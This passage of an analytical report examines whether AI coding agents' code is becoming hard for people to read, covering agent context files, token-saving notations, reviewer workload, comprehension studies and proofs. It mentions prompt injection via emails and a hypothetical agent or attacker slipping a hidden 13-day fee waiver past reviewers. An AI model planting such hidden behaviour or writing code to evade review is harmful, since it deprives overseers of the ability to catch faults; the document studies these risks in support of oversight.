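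At first, the team put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task, and it had so many instructions that the important ones did not stand out. It also went out of date quickly, and software could not easily check it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents for a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. The agent opens these documents only when it needs them.

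An agent cannot see a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in somebody's memory, so the team writes such decisions into the repository. Automated checks look for outdated documents and missing links between documents. A "doc-gardening" agent searches for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections.

Other checks control the structure of the code. Each part of the product has the same fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, which are programs that check code against rules, block any change that breaks this order. They also enforce naming conventions and limit file size. When a change fails a check, the agent gets an error message with instructions for fixing it.

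These rules alone did not keep the code tidy. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, which supports the concern that an odd habit can spread through a project without further training. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote a set of "golden principles" and scheduled Codex tasks to find violations and propose small fixes. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

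Several of these practices should help people too. The table gives their likely effects, since the team did not measure them.

| Practice | Likely effect on human readers |
|---|---|
| Short map leading to detailed documents | Helps newcomers find what they need |
| Decisions recorded in the repository | Helps anyone who missed the discussion, such as an outside auditor |
| Fixed layers, naming rules and file-size limits | Makes it easier to guess where code is |
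| Regular clean-up by agents | Removes clutter, but gives people more changes to follow |
| Replacing parts of public libraries with the project's own code | Makes the code easy to inspect, but programmers who know the public library have something new to learn |
| Accepting code that people find stylistically odd | Probably slows reading |
| Optional human review | Removes an occasion for a confused reader to object |

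Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, is sympathetic but cautious about the experiment. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), she argues that what makes a programming framework usable for people also tends to make it usable for AI. But she expects developers' tastes to matter less, because people will no longer deal directly with small annoyances in the code. She also points out that OpenAI benefits if readers believe AI can maintain code, and that the account includes too little about how the team verified the product's behaviour. Lopopolo does describe Codex operating the application to reproduce bugs and confirm fixes, but this leaves much of the checking to the system that wrote the code.

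The experiment shows that a team can adopt a standard for accepting code that does not consider human readers. Nobody tested an outside programmer on the resulting code, so it is not known whether people would find it hard to read. A codebase with strict layers and current documentation might be easier to learn than many human-written ones. Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the design will remain coherent over several years.

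### How readable context files are

Far more projects have a context file than have anything like OpenAI's setup. *Agent READMEs* judged these files difficult to read using the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

```
score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences)
                − 84.6 × (syllables / words)
```

The median score was 42 for Claude Code's files, 44 for GitHub Copilot's and 51 for Codex's. Scores below 50 count as difficult. But the formula is a poor guide to technical instructions. "Run tests before committing" scores about 55, which counts as "fairly difficult", because one of its four words, "committing", has three syllables.

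The researchers found the same problem when one of them rated 100 files without seeing the scores. The ratings and the scores had a correlation of only 0.19. High-scoring files were often bare lists of commands, while low-scoring files often gave the fullest account of how the project worked. The files are fairly short, with median lengths between 336 and 535 words, so a developer could read a typical one in a few minutes.

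People may have more trouble with agent instructions that omit reasons than with ones that use long words. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey of 22,854 popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents came without a reason. An agent can obey "never import this library" without knowing why, but a maintainer who wants to change the rule has to find out whether the reason for it still holds.

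### How context files change and go out of date

*Agent READMEs* found that between 59% and 67% of context files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. Developers mostly added text. The median update to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file.

Other projects neglect their files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. *Agent READMEs*, by contrast, looked only at public projects where agents were already contributing, and those developers had more reason to keep the instructions current.

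One person also tends to maintain each file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that the main author accounted for an average of 96% of a file's editing history for AGENTS.md and 91% for CLAUDE.md. Other team members may therefore know little about what the agents have been told to do.

Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They estimate that 2.2% of these references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, which developers write for people. Developers corrected 61% of the references that became wrong when code moved, usually in the same commit as the move.

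Rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian could test 184 of these rules. The existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when the rule was written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. A long-serving developer may know this, but a developer or agent new to the project has to choose whether to follow the rule or the existing code.

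When an instruction file conflicts with the code, agents often follow the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes agents that used floating-point numbers for money because an old rule required it, although the existing code used whole cents. This can cause small errors because floating-point numbers cannot represent every decimal amount exactly. In Codex's own repository, an AGENTS.md file included, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Ghimire and Damian note that a person who finds a folder missing will usually ask a colleague, while an agent may act on the file's false statement. An outdated context file could therefore hinder agents more than people, which is the opposite of a drift toward documents legible mainly to AI systems.

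### Whether context files help agents

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written context files for agents. On average, success rates were 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files and 2 points lower with files that agents had generated, but either difference could easily be due to chance. If agents needed documentation of their own, the files should have made a clear difference. The generated files also increased costs by 23%, mainly because the agents followed the extra instructions and did more testing and exploring.

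Descriptions of a project's structure did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. But when the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated context files raised success by 2.7% on average. This suggests that generated files mostly repeat the project's ordinary documentation, and that agents can use documentation written for people.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect, using newer models. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex, running GPT-5.5, succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it could have missed a substantial effect. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had generally made mistakes in designing or writing the code, which more information about the project would not have prevented.

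One file did seem useful. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it is plausible that such a warning would help an agent or a new human colleague, because neither could learn the suite's running time by reading the code.

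*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found that agents finished faster with the files, and suggests that descriptions of a project's structure may save them some exploring. That explanation conflicts with the results of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. The files seem more likely to save time by stating facts that nobody can infer from the code, and such facts are useful to people too.

The llms.txt convention applies a similar idea to websites. A site publishes a plain-text guide for language models alongside its normal pages. OpenAI's repository includes three reference files of this kind, one of them for uv, a tool for managing Python projects. A separate guide does not make the original pages harder to read, but the two can come to contradict each other, and someone who reads only the pages would not notice.

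### A shorthand for code

Context files are still ordinary prose, but some notations sacrifice human readability to save tokens. In *Token Sugar*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace common Python patterns with short codes. To find the patterns, they searched 15,734 solutions to programming problems for structures that appeared in at least five solutions and could be written in fewer tokens. They kept 799 that were also common enough in the training data for a model to learn.

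One pattern is a loop that adds an item to a list a given number of times. In Python, a loop that adds the same fee once per day could look like this:

```python
for day in range(days):
    fees.append(fee)
```

In the short form, a single new token represents the whole pattern, and only the names remain. Here the word `LOOP` stands in for that token:

```
day LOOP days; fees; fee
```

If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the Python version has 14 tokens and the short form has 7. Real tokenizers often combine neighbouring symbols, so their counts would differ. In one of Sun and colleagues' own examples, the count fell from 19 tokens to 5 with GPT-4's tokenizer.

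Across the whole set of solutions, the shorthand reduced tokens by 15.1%. Sun and colleagues then trained three small models to use it. The best, Qwen-2.5, solved 25.6% of the test problems, compared with 26.2% for a version trained on ordinary Python. The shorthand programs Qwen-2.5 wrote took 11.2% fewer tokens than the same programs written out in full. All the code the models wrote in shorthand converted back to Python without errors.

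A model needs this training to use the shorthand well. GPT-4.1, which had none, completed 94.5% of partly written programs correctly when the first half was in ordinary Python, but only 51.2% when it was in shorthand. Showing it examples of the shorthand raised this to 54.9%. How legible a notation is to a model can therefore depend heavily on whether that model was trained on it.

### Exact and lossy conversion

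A person can't read the short form without knowing what each of the 799 new tokens means, but nobody has to. Sun and colleagues require every conversion to be exactly reversible. If *T* turns a piece of code *c* into shorthand and *T*⁻¹ turns it back, then:

```
T⁻¹(T(c)) = c
```

The model can work with the shorthand while people see ordinary Python. An unoptimised converter took 1.3 milliseconds for each use of a short code, so producing the Python takes almost no time.

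A conversion is lossy when two different originals produce the same short form. Deleting comments can cause this. The comment in the late-fee function says that the library's rules cap every fee at 1000 cents, but another version of the same function might have the comment "Temporary cap, remove in June." Without their comments, the two versions are identical, so no converter can determine which one to restore. A maintainer or a model reading the short form would have to guess whether the cap was still needed.

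Lossy conversion does little harm to people if it produces only a temporary copy for a model to read. Pan and colleagues propose doing this by storing code with its formatting and removing the formatting only for the model. The damage occurs when the shortened copy replaces the original, which could happen by accident if an agent edits a copy that has had its comments removed and then saves the whole file. To prevent this, the software has to apply only the agent's changes to the full version.

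Exact conversion recovers only what the author wrote, so if an agent names its variables `a` and `b`, the expanded code will use those names too. The project also has to keep the table of short codes for as long as it keeps any shorthand. It is safest to store, review and run the expanded code and use the shorthand only inside the model, so that reviewers read the same program that the computer runs.

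Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ShortCoder*, avoid the need for a converter by training models to write shorter but ordinary Python. They argue that special grammars for AI make code much less readable and require extra tools. Their ten rewriting rules reduce tokens by 18.1%. One rule, for example, turns this:

```python
if condition:
    x = true_value
else:
    x = false_value
```

into this:

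```python
x = true_value if condition else false_value
```

The conversion is lossy, because a reader can't tell from the short version whether the programmer wrote one line or four. But it preserves the names and the logic, and an experienced Python programmer can read either version. Another rule replaces nested conditions with a flat list of alternatives, which many people would find easier to follow.

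Some rules are safe only in certain contexts. For example, one rule combines `a = 1`, `b = 1` and `c = 1` into `a = b = c = 1`. This works for numbers, but if the value were an empty list, all three names would refer to the same list, so adding an item to `a` would also add it to `b` and `c`. Even a rule that leaves the code readable therefore needs tests to confirm that it preserves the program's behaviour.

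### Formats for prompts and data

Some designers create notations for models for reasons other than cost. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBM's markup language of the same name, which labels which parts of a prompt are instructions and which are data. Without these labels, a model that summarises an email may obey a command hidden in it.

LLMON also labels each item with its place in the structure, as in `email.header.from`. Formats like JSON, the usual text format for exchanging data between programs, show this by nesting items inside one another. A model reads a text from beginning to end and may lose track of a section that began thousands of tokens earlier. People also have this difficulty with deep nesting, so the labels probably help both.

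Hind and colleagues were not trying to save tokens, but the version of LLMON they designed for models uses special tokens and is tedious for people to read or write. They therefore designed a second notation for people, along with software that converts between the two. In early tests, using LLMON in training improved accuracy by 74.2 percentage points, and using it to control how a model ran improved accuracy by 29.3 points.

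TOON, short for Token-Oriented Object Notation, is a more direct attempt to save tokens. Its designers intended it as a lossless replacement for JSON. A list of two late books might look like this in JSON:

```json
{"loans": [{"title": "Emma", "daysLate": 10},
           {"title": "Dune", "daysLate": 2}]}
```

TOON gives the column names once and then lists the values:

```
loans[2]{title,daysLate}:
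  Emma,10
  Dune,2
```

By the same simple count as before, the JSON version has 39 tokens and the TOON version has 16. The TOON version is arguably easier for a person to read, because it resembles a table. Saving tokens therefore need not make a text less legible to people.

TOON's drawback is that models are much more familiar with JSON than with TOON. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of tool-use tasks. When the models only had to read TOON, it saved 2% to 18% of tokens, depending on the model, but average accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points. The effects varied widely between tasks. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on one set of tasks but rose by 13 points on another.

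The savings could disappear when the models also had to write TOON. If a formatting mistake prevented the software from carrying out a request, the model had to try again. As a result, Qwen3-32B used 8% more tokens than with JSON when it reasoned step by step, and 11% more when it did not. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) also found that plain JSON gave the most accurate output, and that the instructions needed to explain TOON often reduced its savings on short texts.

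### Whether a new programming language would pay

A company could go further and design a programming language for agents, without concern for human readers. The closest evidence on whether this would save money comes from *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which compared five models on 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. OCaml is an established language, but models have seen far less of it than of Python or Java. Success rates were mostly similar across languages, but agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens in OCaml as in Python for the same problem, depending on the model.

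The length of the programs explains little of this gap for the three open models. Their OCaml programs had a median length of 272 tokens, compared with 276 in Java and 303 in Rust. The agents spent the extra tokens mainly on correcting mistakes. When the model Gemma got stuck in OCaml, 92% of its failed attempts did not compile, meaning the computer could not turn them into a program it could run. Agents also sometimes solved a problem in Python first and translated the answer. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27% of the OCaml problems.

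For the open models, the finished program made up only 5.8% of the output tokens in a typical Python run. Most of the rest went on reasoning, earlier attempts and tests. A new language that halved the length of the final program would therefore save only about 3% of output tokens, and the extra mistakes in an unfamiliar language would add far more. Shorter earlier drafts would make the real saving somewhat larger, but the reasoning would not shrink.

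The calculation is closer for GPT-5.5, a more efficient model that used a median of only 643 output tokens in Python. If its programs were about as long as those of the open models (190 tokens), they would account for roughly 30% of its output, and halving them would save about 15%. GPT-5.5 used 30% more tokens in OCaml than in Python. OCaml's longer programs might explain about 13 percentage points of this increase, which leaves 17 for the extra work. By this rough estimate, a language half as long as Python but as unfamiliar as OCaml would slightly increase the number of output tokens.

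A new language would start at a greater disadvantage than OCaml, because models' training data would contain none of it. It would also lack Python's libraries and tools. But the contest problems started from an empty file, while an agent on a large project spends much of its effort reading existing code. Shorter code would save tokens every time the agent read it, so the savings could be greater in a large repository. Newer models may also adapt better to unfamiliar languages, and a company that trains its own models could train them on the new one.

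Even a company willing to pay for that training would probably do better with an exact shorthand for an existing language. A converter can automatically turn the large supply of existing programs into training material. Sun and colleagues used this method on 623,887 Python files, leaving a quarter of the training samples in ordinary Python so that the models could still use it. When the shorthand is expanded, the code still works with existing libraries and people can still read it, so giving up the human version would save little more.

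## How hard-to-read code weakens human oversight

A readable version of the code helps only if somebody reads it. People read code to approve changes, find faults, deal with failures, conduct audits, and avoid depending on a particular model. Poor legibility affects each task differently, and usually one part of a task becomes harder long before the whole task becomes impossible.

### What people do by reading code

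Approving a change takes several judgements. A chapter on Google's practice, published by Google's open-source Abseil project, describes a common two-step process in which a colleague checks that the code is correct, and then an owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there. According to the textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*, a reviewer has to keep in mind the existing system, the proposed change and their ideal solution. Reviewers mostly read from start to finish only when a change has fewer than 175 lines, and choose where to look in longer ones. As code gets harder to read, they probably stop comparing it with a better solution first, because that comparison takes the most thought. They can still see that the tests pass and approve the change, so the project's records look the same as before.

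To find faults, reviewers need unusual code to stand out. Suppose an agent, or an attacker who has influenced it, changes the late-fee function to waive the fee for any book that is exactly 13 days late. In the readable version, most reviewers would question the condition `daysLate == 13`. In the one-line version, the condition is `b==13`, surrounded by other one-letter names. When code is this hard to read, reviewers first lose the ability to tell a suspicious oddity from an ordinary one. This matters most for behaviour that somebody has hidden, because testers do not know which inputs to try. Tests for 0, 5, 10 and 100 days, for example, would pass in both versions.

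Hard-to-read code first slows engineers down when software fails in use, and they may have only minutes to find the cause. They can often restore the previous version without understanding the fault. But that doesn't undo the wrong fees the library has already charged, and it doesn't help if the fault is months old, because the previous version probably has it too.

An auditor who checks software against a law or a contract has usually never worked on the project. She needs to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and that link is easy to lose. For example, if no comment explains why the code caps a fee, she can test the cap, but she has to ask the company she is auditing why it exists.

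A company that wants to switch AI suppliers or keep working during an outage needs people or another model to take over the code. As code gets harder to read, small, urgent fixes by hand are likely to become impractical first. Another model may cope better than the staff, unless the old agent relied on something like Codex's encrypted summaries, which another supplier's model presumably cannot use.

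### Too much code, or code that is too hard to read

People may also stop reading because there is too much code, however clear it is. OpenAI's agent-written product shows how large this effect can be. Its pull requests averaged about 670 lines, nearly four times the length at which reviewers tend to stop reading straight through. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. If a careful reader gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour, the daily load is:

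```
670 lines × 3.5 pull requests ≈ 2,300 lines per engineer
2,300 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 6 hours
2,300 lines ÷ 200 lines an hour ≈ 12 hours
```

The reading speed is an assumption, and real speeds vary with the code and how carefully someone reads, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact speed. To finish in eight hours, with no time for other work, an engineer would have to understand a new line about every 12 seconds.

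The actual review load was probably higher. The average of 670 lines includes only those still in the repository after five months, but reviewers would also have had to read the code that Codex wrote and later replaced. The average of 3.5 pull requests a day also matches the team's total of about 1,500 only if weekends are included. Counting only working days, the average is nearly five pull requests, or about 3,200 lines, a day. However, the line count includes documentation and internal tools, some of which need less careful reading.

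Readability affects how much a person can check, though better readability alone would not make that load manageable. An engineer who reads 300 lines an hour for two hours a day covers 600 lines, about a quarter of the daily 2,300. If the code takes twice as long to read, she covers an eighth. She also gets worse at choosing which changes to read closely, because she has to understand a change a little before she can make that choice.

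*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

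| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on reviewers' attention. The study did not measure readability, so it cannot show whether harder-to-read code made the problem worse.

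After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The delay may mean that reviewers needed more time to understand the code, though He and colleagues attribute it mainly to limited review capacity. They also warn that the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways they could not measure.

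The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage to maintainability. A team can gradually lose its understanding of its code without reverting more changes, at least until something breaks.

### How well people understand code a model wrote for them

Writing code teaches the author how it works, and someone who only approves an agent's change doesn't learn this. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the difference with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small Java task alone, solved another with help from a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's own solutions and five in a ready-made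 solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

| Code | Faults found | Average time | Marks in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Using the model had little downside here, adding half a minute of checking and saving ten minutes of writing. But each task involved a single method, and participants returned to it in the same session. The last row is closer to the situation of a reviewer, an auditor, or an engineer called in after a failure, who neither wrote the code nor prompted the model. Participants in that row missed a third of the faults and raised more false alarms. People in that situation have only the text to work from, so its legibility matters more to them than to the author.

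One participant said that human-written code was usually easier to understand and gave the unseen solution as an example, but a model had written that solution too. People's impressions are therefore weak evidence of whether agents' code is harder to read.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used a larger task, in which 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

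Both groups then had to add features using only the chatbot. Of these experiments, this comes closest to testing what happens when people lose access to an agent. The agent users did only slightly better than the other group, even though they started from better websites. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first website, the agent users did worse.

Among the agent users, those with shorter JavaScript files and a smaller proportion of comments understood their code better. With only 27 people, this is a hint at most, but it fits the evidence that agents' redundant comments hinder readers. One student wrote that comments showed where to add new features, but that it was hard to understand everything because they hadn't fully reviewed the code.

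People also need general skill to check code they did not write. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 developers completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the half who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, and they had not been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so had no commercial interest in this result, acknowledges that people will still need the skills to catch errors and provide oversight. The trial lasted about an hour, so it shows slower learning of one library but does not establish a long-term loss of skill.

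All three experiments varied who wrote the code or how much help the author had, but none compared clear agent code with obscure agent code. They show that reviewers of agents' work start with less knowledge than authors do, but not how much drift would add to that disadvantage.

### Whether people still need to read code

Some computer scientists and programmers think that reading code will soon matter much less. Nir Shavit, a professor at MIT, argues in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026) that current models write tidy code only because they learned from people. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but after playing millions of games against themselves, they made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models trained to optimise code to similarly stop coding the way people do. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people can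 test but can study internally only with great effort. AI tools would establish that the programs are correct and safe, and the AI that wrote a program could always change it later.

The comparison with games is weaker than it looks, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so training can measure success completely. A test suite measures only part of what people want from software, and what they want keeps changing. Newer models also haven't moved steadily in the direction Shavit predicts, since OpenAI's recent models wrote tidier code than their predecessors on the same projects. Still, his prediction could come true for any obscure style that helps code pass its tests.

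Shavit's conclusion that readability is no longer necessary does not follow from the prediction. It assumes that people can trust the tools that check the code and that a suitable model will always be available. A company in a dispute with its supplier, or an auditor who suspects the model itself, cannot assume either. Shavit's own university, MIT, still teaches the older view. Its course notes in *Reading 3* (2026) list communicating clearly with future programmers among the aims of good software.

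Alexandru Nedelcu, a programmer, partly agrees with Shavit about training but draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* (2026), he points out that bad design takes months or years to show its effects, while reinforcement learning needs a score immediately. He concludes that models do not learn what makes code maintainable, and that it is dangerous for people to stop reading code, because then they no longer learn from mistakes either.

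Nedelcu argues from experience, not data, and the evidence is mixed. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports his point about learning, and agents that extend their own code tend to make it messier. But He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no loss of maintainability when developers took over code that others had written with AI. The rate of undone changes in their own study also held steady, so it doesn't show the decline he expects, although ten months may be too short by his standard.

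Addy Osmani, who helps build a coding tool and says he is not neutral, takes a position between the two. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) argues that every change still needs some review and a person responsible for releasing it, but that this person need not read every line. He thinks how quickly an industry can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss. A mistake in a web page's colours is easy to check for and undo, unlike one that deletes customers' records. Willison quotes Osmani and two colleagues making a similar point, that whether a human read the code is an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

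Osmani's own evidence shows that automated review is useful but incomplete. Anthropic estimated that such review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human reading was also unreliable, since people had missed most of those bugs. Osmani also cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. The rest included teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. Automated bug detection does not replace those uses of review, which depend heavily on people being able to understand the code.

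Of these positions, Osmani's fits the evidence best, because people already can't read all the code in projects like OpenAI's. But it requires the code to stay readable, because the person responsible for a change has to decide how closely to review it, and that decision means little if she would learn nothing by looking more closely.

### Asking a model to explain the code

The usual reply is that a model can explain any code people cannot read. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, makes this case with a short function that he deliberately obscured. The function sorts the letters of a word alphabetically by repeatedly swapping neighbours until nothing moves. It is written in Haskell, which many programmers find difficult. He suggests asking a model to explain it as if to a child, using Python, and gives an example of such an explanation.

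The explanation is useful because someone who has never seen Haskell can learn in seconds what the function does, and so can a maintainer facing old, uncommented code. But it contains two slips. The variable `moved` in the Python version is described as showing whether anything moved, but it is true when nothing did. The order is also not quite alphabetical, because capital letters come before lowercase ones, so "aB" becomes "Ba".

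Neither slip matters in a toy example, but in a payroll system, a programmer who trusted the name `moved` could reverse a condition. To notice the slip, a person has to be able to read the Python, so the explanation has to be legible even if the original is not. She also has to compare the Python with something, such as the original code or the results of running it.

The evidence is mixed on how much people learn from such explanations. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two developers who had the AI write code and then asked questions about it averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who handed over all the work averaged 39%. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64% on comprehension, about the same as those who pasted in the task's requirements (65%). In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 10 of 15 participants said that GitHub Copilot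 had not helped them understand an existing codebase, and those who asked for explanations found them insufficient. The groups are tiny, and people who choose to ask questions may differ from those who don't.

A harder problem arises when the model that explains the code makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. The share of changes that contain a fault nobody notices is:

```
P(unnoticed fault) = P(fault) × P(explainer misses it, given the fault)
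```

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault, and a second model explains the changes to a human reviewer. If the explainer misses 20% of the faults, 2% of all changes go through with an unnoticed fault. But if both models misread the requirement in the same way, the explainer might miss 70% of the agent's faults, and the figure would rise to 7%. Testing the explainer on faults that people planted would not reveal this higher miss rate, because those faults would not be typical of the agent's mistakes.

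There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with code, and the nearest comparison comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Shared criticisms can be correct, so these figures don't measure shared errors, but they suggest that three AI reviewers provide less independent checking than three people would.

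Using a model from a different company might reduce the overlap, although companies train on much of the same public code. It is more reliable to test the explanation's predictions by running the program. If the late-fee function gives members seven free days according to the explanation, a person can try it with seven days and with eight. This catches false statements but not omissions, so it can miss the 13-day waiver if the explanation leaves it out and nobody asks about it.

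### Proofs and tests as substitutes for reading

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. In formal verification, an author states a property of a program precisely and proves that the program always has it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. Kleppmann (*Prediction*, 2025) would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. It does no harm if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

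Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that formal verification is now practical for some properties of real software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would take a person 450,000 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. They may be among the least human-legible artifacts a model has produced, but this does almost no harm to oversight because a proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them.

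People do have to understand what the proofs establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 small programs that feed data into the libraries finish normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not establish that a library computes the right answer.

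The late-fee function shows how much this leaves open. A proof that it never crashes would hold equally for a version that charges 2,500 cents a day instead of 25, or one that contains the 13-day waiver. To rule those out, somebody has to write down what the fee should be:

```
For every whole number daysLate from 0 to 1,000,000:
  fee = 0                                     if daysLate ≤ grace
  fee = min(25 × (daysLate − grace), 1000)    otherwise
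where grace = 7 for members and 3 for everyone else
```

The upper limit is necessary because Java's ordinary whole numbers cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger product wraps around to a negative number. For a non-member whose book is about 235,000 years late, the function would return a fee of roughly minus 21 million dollars. An attempt to prove the function correct without the limit would fail and reveal the error, but few testers would try such a large number. In a bank's software, realistic inputs might cause the same kind of error.

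This specification is about as long as the function, so reading it instead of the code saves little work. For a complicated program, such as one that sorts a huge database quickly, the specification can be far shorter than the code, and proofs then save much more reading. Proofs save little reading for business rules like the late fee, and no proof can establish that the library really allows members seven days. Someone who knows the library's rules has to compare them with the specification.

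Tests have the same weakness and cover fewer cases. If one agent misunderstands the rule and writes both the code and the tests, the tests will pass even though both are wrong. For example, the tests might list zero as the correct fee after 13 days. A reviewer with little time may therefore learn more from the expected results in the tests than from the code.

Even with good proofs and tests, people have to read the specification, its assumptions, the expected results and any change that weakens a check. They also have to read whatever controls which files, accounts and networks the software can reach, because a loan program can calculate fees as specified and still send borrowers' names to a stranger. All this is much shorter than the full code, but agents can write it too. If they filled a specification with invented labels and left out context, a reviewer would not understand what a valid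 proof had shown.

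## How to measure drift

None of the studies so far gave people and a fixed model the same tasks on older and newer agent-written code, but several used methods that a study of drift could borrow.

### The gap between people and models

Let *H* be the percentage of tasks that people get right, and *M* the percentage that a model gets right. The tasks could be questions about what code does, or bugs to repair. Both readers work on agent-written code (*a*) and on human-written code for the same purposes (*h*), which gives four scores and a gap, *G*:

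```
G = (H_a − H_h) − (M_a − M_h)
```

The left bracket measures how much better or worse people do on agents' code than on human-written code, and the right bracket measures the same difference for the model. Drift is a fall in *G* over time. The figures in this example are invented.

| | H_a | H_h | M_a | M_h | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 78 | 80 | 90 | 90 | −2 |
| Year two, with drift | 70 | 80 | 93 | 92 | −11 |
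| Year two, worse for both | 70 | 80 | 82 | 92 | 0 |

In year one, people do 2 points worse on agents' code than on the comparison code, and the model does equally well on both. In the second row, people do 10 points worse on agents' code while the model does 1 point better, so *G* falls to −11, which is drift. In the last row, people and the model both do 10 points worse, so *G* is 0 even though the code is worse for both.

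The human-written code is a control. If the participants in year two are better programmers, *H_a* and *H_h* should both rise, and the difference between them should change little. The study still needs a fixed model, because a stronger model that gets nearly everything right would score about the same on both kinds of code.

*G* also depends on the choice of scale. In the last row, both readers lose 10 points, but people's error rate rises from 20% on human code to 30% on agents' code, an increase of half, while the model's rises from 8% to 18%, more than double. Measured by relative error, the model's performance drops more than people's. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results.

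*G* can fall because agents' code has become easier for models to understand while remaining as easy for people as before. That would count as drift but would not make oversight harder, so a study should report *H* and *M* as well as *G*.

### Tests for people

Comprehension questions are the simplest test. They should ask about the purpose of code as well as its output. Counting correct answers within a fixed time measures both speed and accuracy. Speed matters because obscure code may slow people down without making them much less accurate, as meaningless names did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

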